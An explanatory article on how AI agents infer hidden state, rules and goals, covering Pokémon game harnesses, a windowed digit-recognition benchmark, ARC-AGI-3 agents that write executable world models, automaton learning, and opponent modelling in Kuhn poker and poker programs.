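In early 2026, Gemini beat Pokémon Blue again, this time without the minimap, the tile data, or the ready-made path-finding and boulder agents, although it could still write its own path-finding programs. Anthropic has since showcased a run with Claude Fable 5 that relied on vision alone. According to Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design*, removing parts of a harness as models improve is a normal part of the work.

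### What an agent can build on top of a map

The streams changed the model, the map and the tools together. Karten and colleagues ran a more controlled comparison on Pokémon Red and Emerald, with the same frames, text map and buttons in every condition. The minimal harness provided only these, while the expert harness added hand-built sub-agents, a path-finding program, a chart of which attack types beat which, a damage calculator and a list of objectives.

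Continual Harness, the self-refining harness, started out the same as the minimal one. At regular intervals, a second instance of the same model read the recent record and looked for navigation loops, failed tool calls, stalled objectives and missed chances to explore. It then revised the prompt, sub-agents, skills and memory while the game continued. Some runs started from scratch. Others started with the final harness from an earlier run and either kept it fixed or continued refining it. Each condition had at least three runs.

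Milestones such as obtaining a first Pokémon or winning a gym badge marked progress, and the main measure of efficiency was the total number of button presses needed to reach each one. A single command to press A, A and Down counted as three presses, so an agent couldn't improve its score by combining presses into one command. In both games, the self-refining harness reached every monitored milestone with substantially fewer presses than the minimal harness, and closed more than half of the gap between the minimal and expert harnesses.

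Emerald runs lasted 24 hours and covered 31 milestones, up to the third gym. The last column below shows the run's cost per milestone reached.

| Gemini 3 model | Harness | Milestones reached | Cost of model use | Cost per milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pro | Minimal | 98% | $215 | $7.10 |
| Pro | Self-refining, from scratch | 100% | $130 | $4.20 |
| Flash | Minimal | 77% | $30 | $1.30 |
| Flash | Self-refining, inherited | 80% | $42 | $1.70 |
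| Flash-Lite | Minimal | 20% | $11 | $1.80 |
| Flash-Lite | Self-refining, all versions | 3–13% | About $11 or more | $2.70 or more |

For Pro, self-refinement cut the cost by about 40%. For Flash, the results varied so much between runs that a difference of three percentage points means little. Flash-Lite did worse with the harness, because the harness helps only if the model can write usable tools and then use them. Costs per milestone aren't comparable between models, since the weaker ones never reached the later milestones.

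The improvement for Pro came mostly from path-finding. The text map already showed which tiles were walkable, but the minimal agent never ran a program to plan a route across them. The self-refining agents wrote such programs and called them hundreds of times. At first their routes were nearly 50% longer than the shortest possible ones, but the excess soon fell below 10% and stayed there.

The remaining gap to the expert harness was largest in gyms with a lot of dialogue and in long battles, which the text map doesn't describe. Part of the expert harness's advantage was that its tools could read the inventory, the dialogue and the state of a battle directly from memory, while the other harnesses got little from memory beyond the map.

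The paper gives conflicting accounts of the Red runs that inherited a harness and kept refining it. According to the main text, they beat the runs that started from scratch at every milestone. According to an appendix, they fell behind the from-scratch runs, and eventually behind the minimal harness, after the agents had stopped using the inherited sub-agents. Only 6.4% of the sub-agent calls in these runs went to inherited sub-agents. It is therefore unsettled whether refinement carries over from one run to the next in Red.

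### Gathering evidence, assembling it and reading it

An agent that fails with a partial view may not have looked in the right places, may have combined its views badly, or may have misread the result. *MNIST-PRO* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) separates these causes with a simple task. The agent has to identify a handwritten digit in a 224 × 224 pixel image, but sees only a 64 × 64 window. It can move the window 32 pixels at a time and has 36 steps, enough to cover the whole image. A harder version puts two digits side by side and allows 78 steps.

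Ten models played 100 rounds of each version. Most could name a single digit at least 88% of the time when they saw the whole image, but they did much worse through the window. Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy fell from 99% to 38%, even though it could look back at all its earlier views.

Toh and colleagues also removed the earlier views and made the models rely on written memory. In one condition, the models wrote free-form notes. In the other, they also kept a grid map, with coordinates for each view and a description of what it showed. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the grid map cut the share of moves that returned to an old position from 45.1% to 13.6% in the two-digit version, and raised accuracy from 6% to 28%. But Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 20% with notes alone and 14% with the map. With the map, Gemini 3.7 Flash got better at digits with open curves, such as 2 and 3, but worse at digits with closed loops,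 such as 6 and 8.

To find out where the information was being lost, the researchers took the views each model had collected while keeping notes and used a program to paste them into one picture at the correct positions. The model then answered again from that picture, which arranged the evidence better but added nothing new.

| Model | Whole image: one digit / two digits | Own notes | Same views assembled by a program |
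|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95% / 89% | 38% / 18% | 81% / 69% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93% / 91% | 41% / 13% | 76% / 67% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 98% / 97% | 54% / 6% | 81% / 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88% / 82% | 29% / 0% | 55% / 6% |

With 100 rounds per cell, chance could explain a gap of a few points, but not a rise from 13% to 67%. The Claude models had gathered most of the information they needed but failed to put it together. GPT-5.6 Sol gained little on two digits because it had stopped too early, after seeing less than half of the strokes.

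A further test separated gathering from reading by having a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with more reasoning time collect two-digit views while keeping notes, and Gemini 3.7 Flash read the assembled pictures. Gemini was right 86.8% of the time when the picture contained both digits and never when one was missing. Only 38% of the pictures contained both, which limited the overall score to 33%. For single digits, Gemini read the pictures correctly 84.3% of the time, against 66.5% for the model that had collected them, so reading was a separate weakness of the collecting model.

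Showing the assembled picture after every step worked less well than showing it once at the end. Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 68% on single digits when it saw the picture after every step, compared with 81% when the picture was assembled afterwards from its note-keeping rounds. It also stopped sooner, after 5.6 steps on average instead of 7.9. Toh and colleagues suggest that an unfinished picture may confuse the model or make it answer too early. The same could happen with a half-filled minimap, although nobody has tested this in Pokémon.

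### Screenshots, accessibility trees and tool replies

Agents that operate a computer depend on their interface in the same way. Li and colleagues treat the interface as the observation function of a POMDP, so replacing a screenshot with a page's HTML changes what the agent can infer.

When an agent is buying something from an online shop, a screenshot shows the layout, photographs, colors and any warning on the visible part of the page. It doesn't show the contents of closed menus, anything further down the page or the addresses behind the links.

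An accessibility tree is a structured list of the elements on a page, which browsers and operating systems provide for screen readers. It gives each element's role, name and state, for example a checkbox called "Gift wrap" that is ticked, so the agent doesn't have to recognize the tick from pixels. It often includes elements that have scrolled out of view. But a price chart may appear as one unlabeled image, and a button may have no name if the site's programmers didn't give it one.

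A tool's reply can be more exact than either. If the agent asks the shop's software for the status of an order, it might receive "paid". But the reply covers only what the agent asked and what the tool's programmer chose to return. All three kinds of observation can also be out of date. For example, another customer may have bought the last item since the page loaded.

*MNIST-PRO* tests models with their views given as images in a conversation, and again when they can also use files and run programs. Gemini 3.7 Flash identified 75% of single digits and 47% of pairs from images alone, and 88% and 63% with the tools. Without being told to, it wrote programs that assembled the views in three quarters of the single-digit rounds and all of the two-digit ones. Its maps succeeded where the hobbyist's models had failed in 2025 because a program copied the pixels to the right places, so the model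 didn't have to describe them from sight. It also took almost twice as many steps on single digits when it had the tools, so some of the gain came from extra evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra hardly improved with the same tools, going from 30% to 31% on single digits.

A missing error message can also mislead an agent. During a run of Pokémon Yellow Legacy, a modified version of Pokémon Yellow, Gemini was trying to fly to the Power Plant and wrote a program to find it in the menu of destinations. To run the program, it had to put "tool" in its list of buttons, but it put "Down" instead. Karten and colleagues report that the harness ignored the program, pressed Down and returned no error. Gemini concluded that its program had run and recommended "Down", and it sent the same command 842 times. The Power Plant wasn't on the menu, which Gemini inferred only after 1,003 turns, when the cursor had passed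 every city and returned to where it started.

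## How can an agent work out rules and goals that are never stated?

A language model that plays Pokémon has usually read about Pokémon during training. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games designed to remove that advantage by not resembling existing video games and by containing no letters, numbers or recognizable pictures. The games assume only "core knowledge", such as the idea that objects persist, move and collide.

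Each turn, the agent receives a grid of 64 × 64 cells in up to 16 colors, sometimes preceded by the frames of a short animation. It has at most seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nobody tells the agent what the keys do, which shape it controls or what completes a level. In the game ft09, described in *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the agent has to infer that small patterned tiles show which of their neighbors must match a reference color and which must differ from it.

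Every game has at least six levels. The first is easy enough that random play occasionally completes it. Later levels add mechanics and combine them with earlier ones, so a rule the agent learns early stays useful. The game waits while the agent thinks, and only actions count towards the score, Relative Human Action Efficiency (RHAE). An agent scores 100 if it completes every level in no more actions than a human baseline. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) notes that an agent that needs twice as many actions gets only 25% of the credit for that level. Experimenting can therefore lower the score. The agent can restart a level to try something else from the same position, but restarting also counts as an action.

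### Finding an action that separates two rules

After a few moves, an agent can usually think of several rules that fit what it has seen. To choose between two of them, it needs an action for which they predict different frames. It takes that action, compares the result with both predictions and discards any rule whose prediction was wrong.

Lehmann and colleagues traced this process through a run of their agent, Tycho, on the game ls20. The player carries a 3 × 3 pattern that has to match the pattern in a target chamber, and touching a certain tile changes the carried pattern. GPT-5.6 Sol, the model in this run, read each pattern's nine cells, row by row, as a binary number. The rows 010, 110 and 011, for instance, give 179.

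The first contact changed 179 into 461. The tile displayed a pattern with the number 282, and 179 + 282 = 461, so the agent guessed that the tile adds its own number and that the sum wraps around at 512. Under this rule, a second contact on the next level would turn 461 into 231. The result was 413, so the agent dropped the rule. It then suspected that the direction of approach mattered, but it couldn't yet tell because both the direction and the number of earlier contacts had changed.

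On the next level, the agent deliberately touched the tile repeatedly. The fourth contact left it with 410, which is the pattern for 179 rotated by 180 degrees. If rotating a pattern also rotates its successor, the next number had to be 359, which is 461 rotated by 180 degrees, and the fifth contact produced 359. Lehmann and colleagues later read the game's source code and found that the tile steps through a cycle of six fixed patterns, without using arithmetic or direction. The agent's final program used a table of 24 entries that listed the successor of each pattern in each of its four rotations. The table is correct for every pattern that can occur, although the game works differently internally.

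An agent can sometimes test a guess about the rules with a move that also advances its plan. In the game ka59, the agent has to place colored pieces in sockets, and pistons can carry pieces past barriers. The agent first assumed that every piston extends downward, but a search of all 6,888 states reachable under that rule found no way to win. People can solve every level, so the failed search was evidence against the rule. The agent then guessed that a piston extends away from the surface that holds it. The first move of its new plan also showed which way each piston faced, and the twelfth tested whether the piston on the floor would lift a piece through a barrier. Both predictions were correct, and the agent finished in 45 actions, compared with a human baseline of 132.

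Discarding refuted rules works only if the agent reads the results correctly. *Sensi* (Arjmandi, 2026) describes an early ARC-AGI-3 agent in which one language model described the changes between frames, another formed hypotheses, and a third graded how well the agent understood the game. Errors in the descriptions led to rules that were consistent with each other but not with the game, and the grader scored them highly. The agent finished its learning program in about 32 actions but completed no levels, while a simpler version without the grader had completed two.

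### When is a test worth its cost?

Suppose a level has two doors, one 10 steps to the left of the agent and one 10 steps to the right. Only one is the exit, and the agent considers both equally likely. A switch near the starting point reveals the correct door, and the agent needs two actions to reach and press it.

If the agent guesses, it needs 10 actions when it is right and 30 when it is wrong, because it then has to walk 20 steps back to the other door. The average is 20. If it uses the switch, it always needs 2 + 10 = 12. Knowing the right door in advance saves 10 actions on average, which is the value of the information. The test takes 2 actions, so the agent saves 8 on average by using the switch.

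The test becomes less valuable as the agent becomes more confident. If it gives probability p to the door it prefers, guessing takes an average of

10p + 30(1 − p) = 30 − 20p actions.

This is more than 12 whenever p is below 0.9, so an agent that is 80% sure should still press the switch, while one that is 95% sure should walk straight to the door. Long detours also lower the ARC-AGI-3 score sharply. If the human baseline for a level is 12 actions, an agent that takes 30 gets only 16% of the credit.

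A test has no value if the agent would make the same next moves whatever the result. Even a test that could change those moves may take more actions than it saves. If the two doors stood close together and a wrong guess added only two steps, the agent would use two actions on the test to save an average of one.

The agent in this example has a list of the possible answers and their probabilities. In a new game, an agent would need a probability for every program that might describe the game, and Tycho doesn't try to calculate these probabilities. Lehmann and colleagues instead let the language model write down rival rules and decide whether another action is worthwhile.

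### Writing the game as a program

An agent can keep its rules as notes in ordinary language, but notes are easy to misapply and hard to check. Many ARC-AGI-3 agents instead write an executable world model, which is a program that imitates the game. Rodionov (2026), in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents*, described one such agent in May 2026. The program in Tycho needs four functions:

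- `init_state` builds a starting state from the first frame of a level.
- `transition` takes a state and an action and returns the next state.
- `render` draws the frame that belongs to a state, and may leave cells blank where the agent doesn't know what to expect.
- `outcome` decides whether a state means that the level is still going, complete or lost.

To check the program, the harness starts from the first frame, feeds in the recorded actions in order and compares each predicted frame with the real one. If they differ, the agent learns which step and which cells the program got wrong. It can then change the rule and rerun the whole history without taking any new actions.

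Because of aliasing, the `transition` function works on the program's own previous state rather than the latest frame. In ls20, for example, some tiles move back and forth along a track. A single frame doesn't show which way a tile is moving, so the program has to keep the direction in its state.

The last level of ls20 also hides everything more than 20 pixels from the player. The agent's program kept a map of terrain it had seen, so it could plan routes through areas that had gone dark. But the agent had written this map into the program as a fixed template, and the program didn't add terrain that later moves uncovered, so some cells stayed blank even after the game had shown them.

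The frame an agent acts on may not contain all the evidence from the last move. *Kepler* (Wu, 2026) studied one game in which the animation between two frames contained information missing from the final grid. Tycho had the same problem in the game tu93. Its program predicted that the player could safely enter an enemy's cell because the enemy would move away. The move was safe, but the animation showed that the enemy had exploded instead. After the agent corrected the rule, its program reproduced all 168 recorded moves and found a 12-action route that removed two more enemies on the way to the goal.

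Once the program fits the record, the agent can try thousands of action sequences inside it. Level 6 of the game tr87 combines two-stage translation with translation rules that the player can edit, both of which appeared in earlier levels. Tycho's program already had working versions of both. Tycho searched for the set of edits that took the fewest actions and completed the level in 24 actions, against a human baseline of 146.

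A program that fits the whole record can still be wrong about moves the agent hasn't made. The final ls20 program matched every recorded move that Lehmann and colleagues graded, but it had no rule for running out of energy and losing a life. The run never reached that point, so checking the program against the recorded moves could not reveal the missing rule.

### Does a better simulator lead to better play?

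Lehmann and colleagues tested four policies for managing these programs. They ran Claude Opus 4.8 once per policy on all 25 public games, which have 183 levels. Under every policy, the acting agent could search its full record and run code. Under the first, it did not have to maintain a program. Under the second, it wrote and edited one itself whenever it chose to. Under the third, it could ask a second agent, the builder, to write and edit it. Under the fourth, the harness called the builder when a check failed, a new level began or the acting agent lost an attempt.

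| Policy | RHAE | Levels completed | Next frame predicted correctly | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No program | 79.07 | 157 | – | $5,660 |
| Acting agent writes it | 85.36 | 162 | 13.9% | $7,270 |
| Builder on request | 88.49 | 166 | 16.2% | $5,780 |
| Automatic repair | 83.07 | 162 | 88.1% | $8,030 |

Automatic repair produced by far the most accurate predictions but the lowest score of the three policies that used programs. It scored low partly because it spent so much of the budget on repairs. The harness called the builder 1,192 times, compared with 147 times on request, and five games ended because they had used up their allowance of model calls. The repaired program was also often unavailable. It ran successfully before only 52% of the agent's moves, and its 88.1% accuracy covers only moves with a working prediction. If every missing prediction counts as wrong, its accuracy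 falls to 45.5%, still far above the 13.5% for the builder on request.

The measure of accuracy is also stricter than good play requires. A prediction counts as correct only if every cell it fills in is right, so a mistake in a status bar makes the whole prediction count as wrong. Lehmann and colleagues prove that a plan will work in the real game if the program correctly predicts the frame, available actions and outcome after every step of the plan, even if the program is wrong elsewhere.

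The ranking is uncertain because each policy was run only once. To see how much it depends on the choice of games, Lehmann and colleagues repeatedly resampled the 25 results. The policy that builds a program on request beat the policy without a program by 9.42 points, with a 95% interval from 3.97 to 15.76. The intervals for the differences among the three policies with programs all include zero. The evidence that a program helps is therefore stronger than the evidence that asking for one beats automatic repair.

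They then tested the builder-on-request policy with two stronger models, again running each game once. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 100.00 and completed all 183 levels in 7,766 actions. Claude Opus 5 also scored 100.00, using 6,641 actions, 61% fewer than the total of the human baselines.

### Why predicting motion is not the same as knowing the goal

The agent gets evidence about how things move from every action, but it gets direct evidence about the goal only when a level ends. The Opus 4.8 run with the builder on request completed 166 levels in 10,354 actions. Until the agent completes its first level, almost any position it has not yet reached could be the goal.

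In the game sk48, under the same policy, the builder wrote a simulator of a gripper and colored blocks and repeatedly reported that it reproduced every observed move. A picture at the edge of the screen seemed to hint at the goal, so the agents guessed that the blocks had to form a horizontal train, then a vertical stack, then several variants of these. For each guess, the simulator produced a long and accurate plan, which the agent carried out, but after 13 calls to the builder and 314 actions, it hadn't completed a single level. Each failed plan ruled out little more than one guess, as in the combination lock.

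The goal could be inferred, since the run with automatic repair completed all eight levels of sk48. Across all games, the automatically repaired programs predicted 78% of level completions, compared with 20% for those built on request. Neither set of programs predicted any of the few deaths that Lehmann and colleagues could check.

Each game's easy first level helps, because a player who completes it by luck sees an example of success. The agent still has to generalize correctly from that example. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that earlier models often understood an action's immediate effect but misunderstood the game as a whole.

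### Which parts of the method matter?

Rodionov's first agent combined a program, instructions to simplify it and a check against the record, so its score couldn't show which of these helped. To separate their effects, Rodionov compared several versions of the agent in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026). The simplest version only had to keep a written description of the game. The next added a program, the one after that added regular prompts to simplify it, and the last added a fixed format with tools that replay the full history. All of them could run code, so even the text version could write short scripts and throw them away.

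| Model and reasoning effort | Text | Program | With simplification | With verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, high | 34.16 | 33.54 | 30.60 | 39.16 |
| GPT-5.4, extra high | 40.67 | 44.72 | 53.10 | 53.72 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 58.85 | 51.16 | 58.35 | 65.64 |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 72.51 | 69.70 | 73.09 | 74.78 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 92.34 | – | – | 98.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 95.97 | – | – | 98.77 |

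The scores are RHAE on the 25 public games, and the last two rows come from a slightly updated harness. The verification version scored highest every time, but using a stronger model usually raised the score more than using a better method. With GPT-5.5, requiring the agent to write a program without giving it the checking tools lowered the score. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the verification version used about three times as many price-weighted tokens as the text version.

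Verification looks better in Rodionov's harness than automatic repair does in Tycho. Rodionov's agent decided when to run the checks and how much work to put into an error, while Tycho's automatic policy sent every failed check to the builder. This may explain the difference, although the models and prompts differed too.

In *Schema*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) use the program both before and while the agent acts. Their harness checks the program against the full history, uses it to search for a plan, and carries out the plan one action at a time, predicting each frame first. As long as the predictions are correct, the harness doesn't need to call the language model. At the first wrong prediction, it cancels the rest of the plan. The researchers ran Opus 4.8 on the ten public games with the longest human baselines, removing one part of the harness at a time.

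| Version of Schema | RHAE |
|---|---|
| Complete | 72.9 |
| No check against the history | 62.3 |
| No search for plans | 59.2 |
| Written notes instead of a program | 58.8 |
| No check while carrying out a plan | 52.4 |

Removing the check during a plan did the most damage. On one level of ls20, the agent assumed that it could reuse refueling stations. Without the check, it made 42 more moves after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Checking the program against the history helps the agent keep what it learned earlier. In ar25, an agent without this check changed its program to fit the current level, and the program then reproduced only 65.2% of the history, down from 97.7%. An agent with a program but no history check scored only 3.5 points more than one with written notes, which fits Rodionov's finding that an unchecked program adds little.

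Zhao and colleagues' agent writes its rules in a plain-language rulebook and compiles them into a program. It accepts new code only if the code reproduces the recorded frames exactly and the language model judges it faithful to the rulebook. It also scored 100.0 on the public games.

Scores near the top of the scale are comparable only if the number of attempts is similar, because keeping the better of two results can raise a score but never lower it. The Schema team first announced a score of 98.98 in July 2026. Lehmann and colleagues point out that the team had run Opus 4.8 on every game, rerun those that scored below 80 with Claude Fable 5, and kept the better result.

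| System | Model | RHAE | How the score arose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tycho | Opus 5 | 100.00 | One run per game |
| Tycho | GPT-5.6 Sol | 100.00 | One run per game |
| Kepler | Opus 5 | 100.00 | One fixed setup, no reruns chosen by score |
| Schema, September | Fable 5 | 99.2 | One model for all games |
| Schema, July | Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 | 98.98 | Low-scoring games rerun, better result kept |
| Rodionov, verification | GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.97 | One run per game |
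| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 | 97.4 | Some games rerun, better result kept |
| PRO-LONG | Fable 5 | 94.6 | One run per game |

All of these scores are for public games. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2% on ARC Prize's own test in mid-2026. Much of the gap probably comes from the harness. Zeng and colleagues ran Opus 4.8, Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol on the same public games, and the models scored between 1.2% and 20.2% with ARC Prize's basic harness and between 86.1% and 99.2% with Schema.

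### Learning a hidden machine by asking questions

Computer scientists have long studied a simpler version of this problem, in which the hidden environment is a deterministic finite automaton. This is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads a word letter by letter. Each letter moves it to its next state, and it accepts or rejects the word depending on the state it ends in. The learner sees only whether the machine accepts the word.

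Consider a machine that accepts a word if the number of a's in it is divisible by three. It rejects both "a" and "aa", so these results alone don't show whether the two words lead to the same state. If the learner adds another "a" to each, the machine rejects "aa" and accepts "aaa", which means the original words lead to different states.

Menaged, Lior and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM Agents Infer World Models?*, gave language models two tools for inferring a hidden machine. A membership query asks whether the machine accepts a particular word. An equivalence query proposes a complete machine, and the reply either confirms it or gives a counterexample, a word on which the proposal is wrong. Counterexamples can greatly reduce the number of queries needed. If a machine accepts only one ten-letter word of a's and b's, a learner with membership queries alone may have to try all 1,024 candidates.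 With an equivalence query, it can propose a machine that rejects everything, and the counterexample will be the accepted word.

The task quickly gets harder as the machine grows. With two letters, the rules of a four-state machine can be filled in about a million ways and those of a nine-state machine in about 8 × 10¹⁹, although many of these describe the same behavior. Classic algorithms keep the task manageable by choosing questions whose answers tell states apart, and the number of questions they need grows only polynomially.

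Menaged and colleagues tested six models on 80 machines and allowed each model twice as many queries as the better of two classic algorithms needed. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model, identified 85% of machines with four or five states. With eight or nine states, no model identified more than 25%, while the classic algorithms identified all of them. Even when Gemini succeeded on these larger machines, it used about 46% more queries than one of the algorithms. The models often made uninformative queries or proposed machines that contradicted earlier answers.

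The study appeared in June 2026, so it doesn't cover the newest models. Its test was harsh in that the models received the full list of questions and answers at each step but not their own earlier reasoning, and their only tools were the two kinds of query. ARC-AGI-3 is harsher in other ways. A membership query always begins from the same starting state, while an ARC-AGI-3 player has to use actions to get back to the start. The player also has no equivalence query, so it discovers an error in its rules only when a move turns out differently than expected.

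In a later test, Zeng and colleagues ran a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra, with Schema, which let it store and check its rules. They used the 21 public games in DiG-bench, a set of text games with unstated rules. At medium reasoning effort, the model won 11 games and lost 96 lives with the basic harness, compared with 19 games and 34 lives with Schema. At maximum effort, it won 19 games with the basic harness and all 21 with Schema. In one game, the agent can ask whether strings satisfy a hidden rule before it takes a quiz on new strings, and it loses one of a few lives for each wrong answer. With Schema, the agent tried strings with different letter orders and counts until only one of its rules fitted, and only then answered the quiz.

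## What can an agent infer about an opponent's cards, plans or intent?

An opponent may start to play differently once it notices that an agent is studying it, whereas a puzzle game's rules stay the same. What the agent can infer from the opponent's actions therefore depends on whether the opponent follows a fixed script or chooses its actions partly for the impression they make.

### Scripted characters and strategic opponents

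Suppose a guard in a game walks four steps up a corridor and four steps back. Its "intent" is a rule and a step counter. An agent that has watched one full round can predict the next, and the script involves no deception. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, notes that if such a script has a limited number of internal states, the agent can include them in the environment's state and treat the game as a single-agent problem. The agent can still miss a branch of the script it has never triggered.

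Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem* that two-player poker becomes a POMDP when the opponent's policy is fixed. The opponent's cards are hidden state, and the policy determines how likely each bet is with each card. Garrido-Merchán warns that this stops working when the opponent is also learning. The agent's older observations then describe a strategy the opponent no longer uses.

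### A Queen in Kuhn poker

Harold Kuhn devised a tiny version of poker in 1950 that shows how inferring an opponent's card depends on what is assumed about the opponent's policy. The deck contains a Jack, a Queen and a King. Each of the two players puts one chip into the pot and receives one card, and nobody sees the third. The first player can check (pass without betting) or bet one more chip. After a check, the second player has the same choice. A player who faces a bet can fold and lose the pot, or call by matching the bet. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

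Suppose the agent holds the Queen, checks, and sees the opponent bet. Folding loses the one chip already in the pot. Calling wins two chips if the opponent has the Jack and loses two if the opponent has the King. If p is the probability of a Jack, calling therefore gives an average of

2p − 2(1 − p) = 4p − 2.

This equals −1, the result of folding, when p = 1/4. Above 1/4 the agent should call, and below it the agent should fold.

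Before the bet, the Jack and the King were equally likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the opponent has a Jack after it bets is its betting rate with a Jack, divided by the sum of its betting rates with a Jack and with a King. The table applies this to four opponents. Nit, Maniac and AlwaysBetJacks are fixed strategies that Murgoci and colleagues wrote for their experiments.

| Opponent | Bets a Jack | Bets a King | Chance of a Jack after a bet | Average result of calling |
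|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nit | Never | Always | 0 | −2 |
| Equilibrium player | 1/3 of the time | Always | 1/4 | −1 |
| Maniac | Always | Always | 1/2 | 0 |
| AlwaysBetJacks | Always | Never | 1 | +2 |

The agent sees the same bet in every row, and the correct inference ranges from "certainly a King" to "certainly a Jack".

### What an equilibrium bet gives away

Kuhn poker has many Nash equilibria, sets of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. In all of them, after a check, the second player bets the King three times as often as the Jack. The first player also keeps this ratio, betting the Jack with some probability α between 0 and 1/3 and the King with probability 3α. *Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) remarks that these strategies contain an element of deception, since a player with the worst card sometimes bets as if it were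 the best.

The ratio of three to one keeps the chance that the opponent holds the Jack at 1/4. If the opponent bluffed with half of its Jacks, the chance would be 1/3, and the agent would gain by always calling. If the opponent bluffed with less than a third of its Jacks, the agent would gain by always folding, and the opponent could then profit by bluffing with every Jack. The agent has to mix calls and folds for the same reason. A first player who holds the Jack loses one chip by checking. Betting loses two chips against a King. Against a Queen, it wins one chip if the player holding the Queen folds and loses two if that player calls. If the player holding the Queen calls a third of the time, the bluff also loses one chip on average, so the first player gains nothing by bluffing more or less often.

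An equilibrium bet carries information because it lowers the chance of a Jack from 1/2 to 1/4, but this leaves the agent at the one probability where calling and folding have the same expected value. Some equilibrium actions reveal more. When α is 1/3, the first player bets every King, so a check rules out a King.

The agent can also use the bet to learn about the opponent's policy. Suppose it thinks the opponent is equally likely to be an equilibrium player or a Maniac. When the agent holds the Queen and checks, the Maniac always bets and the equilibrium player bets two-thirds of the time, so a bet raises the probability that the opponent is a Maniac to 0.6. If the agent folds, it never sees the card and learns nothing more. If it calls and sees a Jack, the probability rises to 0.75. If it sees a King, the probability falls back to 0.5, because both players bet all their Kings.

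The agent can call here to learn about its opponent without doing worse on average than folding, since calling pays the same as folding against the equilibrium player and one chip more against the Maniac. A strategic opponent could exploit this by bluffing recklessly until the agent learns to call, then betting only Kings.

### Different reasons for the same move

Even with a complete description of how an opponent plays, an agent may be unable to infer what the opponent wants or believes, because players with different beliefs and goals can play identically. Suppose two players always check the Jack when they act first. One believes that a Queen would call half the time, so a bluff would lose 1.25 chips on average, while checking loses only 1. The other believes that a Queen would always fold, so it expects a bluff to lose only 0.5 chips on average, but it checks because it hates losing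 two chips in a single hand.

An experiment might distinguish the two players. If the rules let players show their cards, the agent could fold several Queens face up. The first player should start to bluff once its belief changes, while the second should keep checking. If the rules allow no such test, the agent may not be able to tell the two apart from their play.

Hidden-role games have the same problem. A player in Werewolf who votes to expel an innocent villager may be a werewolf who wants the villager gone, or another villager who has made a mistake.

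### How poker programs reason over public beliefs

A chess program looks a few moves ahead and estimates how good the resulting positions are. *Combining Deep Reinforcement Learning and Search for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) shows why this fails when players have hidden information, using a version of Rock-Paper-Scissors in which a win counts double if either player chose Scissors. The best strategy is to choose Rock 40% of the time, Paper 40% and Scissors 20%. Against an opponent who plays this way, all three choices average zero. A program that looks one move ahead therefore scores all three choices at zero and cannot work out the right proportions.

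One solution is to change what counts as a position. Imagine a card game in which two players each receive one of 52 cards and can fold, call or raise. In a modified version, only a referee sees the cards. On each turn, a player announces the probability of each action for every card it might hold, and the referee picks an action using the probabilities for the actual card. Everyone can then use Bayes' rule to update the probabilities of the cards each player might hold. The players no longer have any private information, yet the best strategies are the same as in the original game.

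A position in the referee's game, called a public belief state, consists of the public actions so far and 104 probabilities, 52 for each player. Garrido-Merchán works out a small example for Kuhn poker, in which the first player always checks with the Jack or Queen and checks with the King two thirds of the time. After a check, an observer without a card assigns probabilities of 0.375 to the first player holding the Jack, 0.375 to the Queen and 0.25 to the King. A second player who holds the Queen can rule that card out, which leaves 0.6 for the Jack and 0.4 for the King.

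*DeepStack* (2017), an early expert-level program for no-limit Texas Hold'em, used this idea by recalculating its strategy each time it had to act. From earlier in the hand, it kept only the probability of each hand it might hold and an estimate of how much each possible opposing hand could still win. DeepStack learned to evaluate positions by training on randomly generated examples. Brown and colleagues compare this to learning Go by placing stones at random, and their own program, ReBeL, learned from positions that came up while it played against itself. ReBeL beat the professional Dong Kim by 0.165 big blinds per hand over 7,500 hands, with a standard deviation of 0.069. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

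The referee's game assumes that everybody knows everybody's policy, which isn't true against a real opponent. A program could compute an equilibrium and assume that the opponent follows it, but a small error in the calculation can then make the program easy to beat. In the modified Rock-Paper-Scissors, a slightly inexact calculation might give Rock a probability of 0.4001 and Paper 0.3999. The program's best reply would be to play Paper every time, and an opponent who expected this would win every round with Scissors. ReBeL avoids this by stopping its calculation at a randomly chosen step and assuming the policies from that step. Its choices can look lopsided in any one hand, but on average they follow an approximate equilibrium.

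ReBeL's guarantees cover only two-player zero-sum games. The method also becomes impractical when the players share very little public information, because the list of possible private situations grows too long. This happens in Recon Chess, where each player sees only part of the board.

### Learning how one opponent plays

An equilibrium strategy for poker doesn't lose on average against any opponent, as long as the players take turns going first. But it wins less than it could against a weak player, and programs such as DeepStack ignore earlier hands. Murgoci and colleagues gave their agent a record of every completed hand against the current opponent, including any cards that were shown. The agent trained against copies of itself and against fixed weak players such as the Maniac.

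Testing the same trained network with the past hands hidden measured how much the record of those hands contributed. Leduc Hold'em, the second game in the table, uses six cards and two rounds of betting. The results are in big blinds won per hand.

| Game and opponents | With past hands | Without past hands |
|---|---|---|
| Kuhn, opponents from training | +0.38 | +0.09 |
| Kuhn, new opponents | +0.10 | +0.03 |
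| Leduc, opponents from training | +1.10 | +0.54 |
| Leduc, new opponents | +1.16 | +0.52 |

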